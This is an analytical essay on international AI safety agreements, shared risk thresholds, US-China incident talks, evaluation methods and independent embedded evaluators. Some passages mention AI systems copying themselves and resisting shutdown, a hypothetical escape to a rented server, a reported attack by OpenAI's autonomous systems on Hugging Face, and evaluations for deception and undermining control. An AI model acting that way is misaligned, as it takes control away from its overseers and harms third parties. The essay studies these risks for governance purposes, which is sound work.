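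In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reports the agreement they reached in Venice later that year. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system won't cross the red lines. Systems below an agreed level of capability, called an early-warning threshold, would need only limited testing. Above it, developers would have to make a detailed case that the system was safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it. States could have different rules but should work towards recognising each other's.

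The red lines don't mention elections, religion or family life, so people with very different politics can accept them. But the red lines still need interpretation. For example, a coding agent that fixes a fault in the software used to train its successor has arguably improved AI by itself. Scientists might disagree about whether that is a breach or routine maintenance. The Venice statement calls for more scientific consensus on the red lines.

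*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger agreement. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference that produced it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They agreed on research priorities for assessing AI's risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling those systems after release.

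The Singapore Consensus made agreement easier by excluding policy and not claiming that its definitions were better than others. It also identified "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing information, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. It treats thresholds as worth working on together but does not agree on a specific one, which would be much harder.

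The two agreements are also less independent than they look. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang attended the Venice meeting and served on the eight-member committee that drafted the Singapore document. The contributors in Singapore spoke for themselves, not their employers. People who attend conferences on AI safety are also likely to be worried about AI's dangers already. The agreements show that specialists from different countries can name the same dangers, but not that their governments will do so.

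### Four risks that governments name

Governments have named some of the same dangers. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, expressed concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and the control of advanced AI.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that this agreement now extends to policy. It draws on *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, and identifies four shared concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It also finds growing agreement on testing powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents afterwards. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*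 (2026) lists India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose approaches are increasingly "complementary", a weaker claim than saying they are the same.

The strongest support comes from the EU. Its code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign the safety chapter to assess all four risks. The other evidence varies in weight:

| Evidence | What it is | Does it bind developers? |
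|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A law that requires companies to assess the risks of the most capable models | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | A law with extra duties for high-performance systems | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A state law on catastrophic risks, signed in 2025 | Yes, in one state |
| President Trump's order of June 2026 | Plans for up to 30 days' government access to models before release | No, it is voluntary |
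| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft in Congress | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Official guidance | No |
| Frameworks from G42 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Documents from an Emirati company and a Chinese laboratory | No |

The laws also differ in detail. California's definition of a catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation. California's law, as passed in 2025, gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft causes death or injury. GCSP proposes a common definition that would include any unauthorised copying of the weights.

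Governments also disagree about which models need special attention. A common measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. GCSP sees a rough consensus forming around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, and South Korea uses about 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would exceed only the European threshold. A count of operations would also capture only part of what China's framework considers when grading a risk.

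Agreement is strongest on biological and chemical weapons. Almost every country had joined treaties against them long before chatbots became a concern, so governments only had to extend an existing rule to a new tool. Few officials would defend a model that helps someone make nerve gas, though people can still disagree about how much ordinary biology a model should withhold.

Governments agree that criminals and terrorists shouldn't have powerful tools for cyberattacks. Many governments want such tools for their own armed forces and spies, so the shared rule is about who may attack.

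Agreement on manipulation is the most doubtful of the four. A Chinese official may consider foreign criticism of the Communist Party an attempt to manipulate the public, while American testers check Chinese models for the Party's talking points. If each side wrote test items on political manipulation, many might be statements the other side considers true. The two governments could probably agree on tests for fake identities and fraud, which don't depend on whose politics is right.

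People partly agree about loss of control. Hardly anyone wants an AI system to copy itself and resist being switched off, but governments disagree about who should have the authority to switch one off.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on

Talks between the United States and China are a more direct test of whether countries can agree on a minimum set of shared values. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is narrow, it is clear what it covers, and neither side had to accept the other's reasons for it.

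At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, their negotiators proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents.

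Beijing didn't immediately comment on that announcement, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides had agreed to the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

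Sceptics can point to gaps in the public statements made before the talks, which didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for an alert also matters. If a model copied itself to a rented server and engineers deleted the copy ten minutes later, before it did any harm, a warning would be required under a threshold of any escape from human control, but not under one of actual harm. Until both governments choose a threshold, they may agree that serious incidents matter without agreeing on which incidents are serious.

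CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders will call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Agreeing on a name doesn't bring them any closer to agreeing on how to test the technology.

The motives on both sides look more like Rawls's modus vivendi than an overlapping consensus. Chow quotes former American officials who favour the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that supports a rule for such reasons may drop the rule once it is far enough ahead.

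But a truce can be useful and last a long time. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept it for the rest of the Cold War without adopting each other's values. There is also some evidence that the United States and China share concerns despite their rivalry. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists, discusses two shared concerns, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. That supports a minimum agreement covering two of GCSP's four risks.

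### What a floor of severe harms leaves out

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America object that such a floor omits their main concern. GCSP acknowledges that India and much of the Global South focus on who can use advanced models and on what terms. He et al. add fair development, control over data and decolonisation to these priorities. But their own method was unlikely to produce a category for access, because it relies on a database of incidents, which records what AI systems did and would not capture a community's lack of them.

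Development appears in agreements that cover almost every country. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, one proposed by the United States on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one proposed by China on helping countries build their capacity to use AI. Neither resolution requires anyone to measure whether poorer countries get access, and a government can support a goal more easily if nobody will measure progress toward it. This weakens the case of optimists who take the resolutions as proof that broad shared values are possible.

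Leaving out access can also lead to the wrong pass mark. Suppose the symptom bot misses 7 in every 100 emergencies, doctors on a telephone line miss 3, and people deciding alone miss 30. Replacing the doctors with the bot in a city with a telephone line would lead to 4 more missed emergencies per 100, while introducing it in a district without doctors would lead to 23 fewer. An international limit of 5 missed emergencies per 100 would keep the bot out of both places. The city and the district need different pass marks, but this isn't a disagreement about values, because both want to save lives. Some disputes over thresholds may therefore be easier to settle than they look, if governments compare the alternatives people have.

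Countries also compete over whose tests become standard. Deshmukh (2026) argues in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that countries without strong rules of their own may end up relying on American evaluations, and that China also wants to spread its values through open models. Studies in India have found stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests capture poorly. An Indian ministry could choose a model with an excellent fairness score and find that it insults Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system.

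Deshmukh proposes "evaluation sovereignty", in which each country's institutions can design and check tests that reflect its own languages, laws and risks. This would help with caste prejudice, because people who live with a prejudice are better at recognising it. But it could also protect a government from criticism, since a state that persecutes a minority could leave that minority out of its own fairness test. Publishing every national test and letting outsiders run it would reduce this danger, because anyone could see which groups were missing.

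### Whether shared methods need shared values

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has gone furthest in trying to share methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil aren't members, and Kenya is the only African member. Agreement within the network is therefore weak evidence that rivals can agree.

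The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 and later removed "safety" from its name. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the change reflects a move towards rigorous and comparable measurement. It may also have made cooperation easier, because members can agree on how to measure a model even when their governments disagree about what safety includes.

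The points the members agree on support this reading. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from AISI, the British institute that coordinates the network, lists eight. For example, evaluators should have clear objectives and report each evaluation separately. They should also consider different languages and cultures, although the list doesn't settle whose standards apply when cultures disagree. None of the eight identifies a harm that every country should test for. The members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to real-world harm.

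NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's July guidance, recommends dividing test questions into three sets: two to five for exploring how a model behaves, most of the rest for refining the instructions given to it, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. In the symptom test, evaluators would set aside 40 to 60 of the 200 messages and not look at them until the end. A Chinese laboratory could follow the same procedure without changing its politics.

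The guidance leaves moral and commercial choices to whoever orders the evaluation. In hiring, for example, a company may prioritise either finding every strong candidate or screening out weak ones, and under the guidance, evaluators should consider the company's objectives. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. Those tests would require people to agree on which behaviour is bad.

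Members have also tested models jointly. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They had to choose which harms to look for, and they chose privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Most legal systems already regulate these matters, and none of them requires a position on a country's politics. A joint test needs some shared values, but a fairly small number may be enough.

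Even purely technical cooperation relies on epistemic values, such as accuracy and replicability, and on a willingness to share results. A government that treats its evaluations as state secrets can't take part fully, however good its methods are.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, a Chinese-led group, propose going further in a report for the World Internet Conference. They find "insufficient consensus on risk perception" and differences in how countries classify and grade risks. They want a UN-centred system in which major economies recognise each other's test results and certificates in high-risk areas. Recognising a certificate requires more agreement than recognising a test result. If a laboratory in Shanghai reports that a medical model missed 4 in 100 emergencies, a regulator in London can accept the count and still reject the model because the regulator's limit is 3. To accept a Shanghai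 certificate, the regulator would also have to accept Shanghai's pass mark.

Recognising other countries' test results would already save money and make models easier to compare. But it is hardest for the most dangerous abilities, where governments agree most about the risks, because those tests are the hardest to share. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, contains questions that would interest a terrorist. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold data on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers.

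Two governments could solve part of this problem by testing the same ten publicly available models, each with its own secret questions, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings closely matched, each government would have some reason to trust the other's result for an eleventh model. If they didn't, both would know they were measuring different things under the same name.

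## How evaluation dimensions could be chosen, and by whom

Two governments could measure different things in their tests and both have good reasons for their choices. At present, a small team of researchers or the company that sells the model usually chooses what to measure. The main proposals would either change who chooses or make the choice easier to check, and people can combine them.

| Proposal | Who chooses | What they publish | How it can fail |
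|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The benchmark's makers, as now | The assumptions behind the score | Readers see the score without the assumptions |
| Plural measurement | The makers choose the list; readers decide what matters most | Separate scores, or comparisons with several populations | Companies quote only their best results |
| Participation | The people a system affects, or a sample of the public | Questions, criteria and ratings | An organised group dominates, or the participants differ from the users |
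| Independence | Evaluators whom the developer neither pays nor selects | Findings and the terms of access | The developer still controls access |

### Stating the values behind a benchmark

For the symptom bot, the disclosure might fit on a page. The testers would write that they chose to measure safety instead of privacy, that doctors from one country set the reference answers, and that their average gives a missed emergency no more weight than a needless trip to hospital. A patients' group could then object to that weighting without working it out from the scoring code.

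*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, drawn from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. One criterion is that a benchmark's makers document their normative assumptions, meaning their views about what is good or acceptable. At least two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

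They found that benchmarks varied greatly in quality and that widely used ones had significant problems. Most benchmarks didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate.

BetterBench gives little weight to disclosing values. Stating normative assumptions is one of its 18 documentation criteria, alongside providing a quick-start guide and commenting the code. A benchmark that met the other 17 perfectly but did not state its assumptions would average 14.2 out of 15 for documentation. The researchers scored only criteria on which they and their interviewees agreed, so their review can show whether a benchmark's makers stated their values, but not whether those values are good.

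*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis by Rebecca Johnson, moves disclosure to the start of the evaluation process. Evaluators first state their worldview and hypothesis, then list the proxies and weights they plan to use, and finally check whether the test is valid. This order keeps them from choosing assumptions to suit the results.

Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't help readers who see only an average score. Someone who sees only an average MMLU score, for example, won't learn from it that the moral questions use American standards. EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* presents one attempt to keep explanations and results together. Makers also can't disclose an assumption they haven't noticed. A team of city doctors might not notice that they had assumed every patient could get to a hospital.

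### Profiles, and weights that readers set

Evaluators can publish a separate score for each dimension instead of one total, as in HELM. A website could then let readers set the weights, though only for qualities that had been measured. On GVS-Bench, the weights they chose would determine whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4 came first.

Letting readers choose the weights works well for qualities that mainly affect them, such as speed and price. It works less well for fairness, because an employer choosing hiring software could give fairness no weight, and the harm would fall on rejected applicants. A regulator could set a minimum fairness score and let buyers choose the other weights.

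Profiles also give companies more results to advertise. Suppose ten models are equally good and which one comes first on each dimension is random. With one score, a company has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. With twelve independent dimensions, it has a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, chance of coming first on at least one. Publishing the full profile lets a careful buyer notice this, but the company can still advertise only its best result.

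### Three kinds of pluralism

A profile doesn't settle what a model should say when its users disagree. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. A steerable model can adopt a particular view when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

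Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want to ban cars from the high street and 40 per cent don't.

| Kind | What the chatbot does | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the reasons on both sides in every reply | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues as a shopkeeper or a cyclist on request | Which views it should refuse to adopt |
| Distributional | Favours the ban in about 60 of 100 conversations | Which population it should match |

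A chatbot that always explained both sides would do well on an Overton test and fail a distributional one, because it would never favour the ban. Matching a population's views is useful for predicting how the town would vote but risky for giving advice. If 15 per cent of residents believed that antibiotics cure flu, a perfectly matched chatbot would give that false answer to about 15 of every 100 people who asked.

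Politics makes the choice between these kinds especially difficult. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people disagree about what it is. They look for ways to approximate it instead. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose defining neutrality by how people judge an AI's replies. They tested this definition with 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 participants.

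Judging replies by each political side's approval means that nobody has to locate the political centre. But the rule needs a minimum level of approval, since a reply that only 20 per cent of each side likes would otherwise pass as balanced. It also fits questions of value better than questions of fact, where an accurate answer may please one side much more than the other.

### Comparing a model with a survey

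*Measuring the Machine* also introduces a distributional test, the World Values Benchmark. It uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and abortion. The test has four steps:

1. Write several versions of each survey question.
2. Measure how likely the model is to give each possible answer.
3. Average the results across the versions and correct for any general preference the model has for certain answer words.
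4. Compare the model's probabilities with the answers that people in each country gave.

Different versions of a question are necessary because wording can change the result. LaMDA, a Google model tested in 2022, gave different answers about family depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

The comparison uses a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*i*) is the share of people who gave answer *i* and *Q*(*i*) is the model's probability of giving it, the divergence can be written as

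D = Σ *P*(*i*) ln(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)).

The divergence is zero when the model's answers match people's answers exactly. Suppose a model says yes to a question 60 per cent of the time, while 70 per cent of people in one country and 20 per cent in another say yes. The divergence is about 0.02 for the first country and 0.33 for the second, so the model is much closer to the first.

Johnson applied the benchmark to PaLM, another Google model from 2022. PaLM's answers about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This result is weak evidence about current models, but unlike an ordinary bias score, it lets readers see whose opinions a model resembles.

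Opinion surveys can't determine whose opinions a model ought to resemble. A developer who wanted the model to match public opinion in every country would have to make it less tolerant of gay people in some countries than in others. Someone who believes in equal rights would reject that plan however accurate the surveys were.

Surveys about AI itself have the same limit. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that promotes public participation in AI, held six discussions with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. That result doesn't show that AI would decide better, or that a chatbot should encourage people to let AI decide for them.

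### Tests written by the people affected

Communities can also write the tests. A well-documented case is Samiksha, an Indian health benchmark that CIP built in mid-2025 with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it.

The researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organisations about what people ask and what makes a reply useful. Fifteen speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Some were questions that someone translating an American medical exam would be unlikely to think of, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever, or what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

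Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had helped write the questions, rated replies from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared pairs of replies and said which they preferred. The researchers didn't write reference answers, because many of the questions had no single correct reply.

The raters preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 to the Indian model Sarvam-M, and put Llama 3.1 last. When GPT-4o acted as the judge, Sarvam-M came first. Across individual replies, the two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.13 with the human scores and 0.40 with each other. The correlations may be low partly because the AI judges gave nearly every reply high marks, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, if an AI model did the marking, a community could write every question and have little influence on the ranking.

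The 15 writers were also a narrow group. They were aged 19 to 36, although the benchmark includes questions about caring for older people. All but one had gone to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a fluent but wrong answer about dengue could have scored well. Clinicians could instead check the facts, while community members judge whether the advice is usable. In a separate Indian test of advice on reproductive and maternal health, 20 medical professionals reviewed the questions.

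That test ran on Weval, CIP's free platform for people who have expertise but may not know how to program. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP and local groups evaluated models on practical questions about voting and civic life. Most models gave generic, irrelevant replies, often even when the prompt explained the local context.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has also tried public deliberation. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a process that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. CIP reports more than 70 per cent consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. This gives the criteria a better claim to public support than a company's own list would have. But the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which criteria people agreed on. If 80 of the 107 concerned faults such as invented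 quotations, the groups could agree on three quarters of the list and still disagree on every criterion that touches their political differences.

Participation can also give an interest group more influence. The Collective Intelligence Project's guest essay *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026) is by two members of Our Secure Future, which promotes women's role in peace and security. They used Weval to test whether models consider women when advising on conflicts. One test item was a request for a military briefing about an armed group and 8,000 displaced people. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol gave professional-sounding advice that never mentioned women or girls, which Our Secure Future counted as a failure.

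The omission could have serious consequences, because the group says that people displaced in such conflicts are mostly women and children. But a veterinary charity could fail the same replies for ignoring livestock. Weval combines contributed tests into leaderboards, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* explains. If every test counted equally, an organisation that wrote nine of the ten tests on a subject would control 90 per cent of the score. Limiting each group's share, or having a panel of citizens choose among the proposed tests, would reduce that risk.

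### Evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose

CIP lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners, and most outside evaluators depend on developers at least for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

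On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

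Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are a useful standard for judging the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| The letter's condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | OpenAI pays no fee, and Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff |
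| Several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four |
| Open publication with limited redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee, but OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and records |

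Transluce says this isn't "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

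The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because a company often hasn't released its most capable models. An OpenAI board committee will receive the full findings, but the public won't. However, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how far to trust a favourable result.

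Evaluators may have conflicts of interest even if they accept no fee. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that, on employment, evaluators only have to state whether they currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

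Funding from a rival of the company being assessed can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from doing the assessment because of it. He doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a conflict of interest doesn't prove a finding wrong. A strict 48-month rule would also exclude some of the people who best understand how these models work.

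A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would help. AI companies could pay into a similar fund while a public body assigned the evaluators, although that body would have fewer qualified organisations to choose from than there were in Gujarat.

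Even then, someone would have to decide what the evaluators examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor with complete editorial freedom on those subjects still wouldn't examine the pay of data labellers, which developers rarely report.

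### The case for a few common tests

More disclosure, dimensions and test writers would give buyers and regulators more to read. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, differences in reporting formats and settings already make it nearly impossible to compare some models. The IBM researcher Leshem Choshen says people choose evaluations "almost always based on gut feeling". He works on EveryEvalEver, a project to record results in a common format. That would make results easier to find and combine, but tests recorded in the same format can still measure different things.

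Requiring every developer to publish results on a few common tests, run under the same settings, would solve more of the problem, because none could avoid a bad result by quoting a more flattering local test. Common tests also let people follow changes over time. If a regulator replaced its questions about pathogens every year, it couldn't easily tell whether models had become more dangerous or the questions had become easier.

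However, a common test gives its makers the most influence. Developers will train their models to do well on it, and Branford and Kraft's complaint that one group's standards are treated as universal is most serious when nobody can opt out. This is a good reason to limit common tests to severe harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent and to facts that don't depend on where people live.

For example, health services in several countries could share the symptom test's 100 emergencies, because a heart attack needs urgent treatment everywhere. Each service could write its own questions about minor complaints, since advice to ask a pharmacist is useless in a district without one. Each could also set its own pass mark.

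Common tests should also have an end date. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues include retirement as the last stage of a benchmark's life, when its makers tell users about their plans and archive the data. With a fixed date, the health services would have to decide again which emergencies to include, and patients' groups that had no say in the first version would have a chance to influence the next one.
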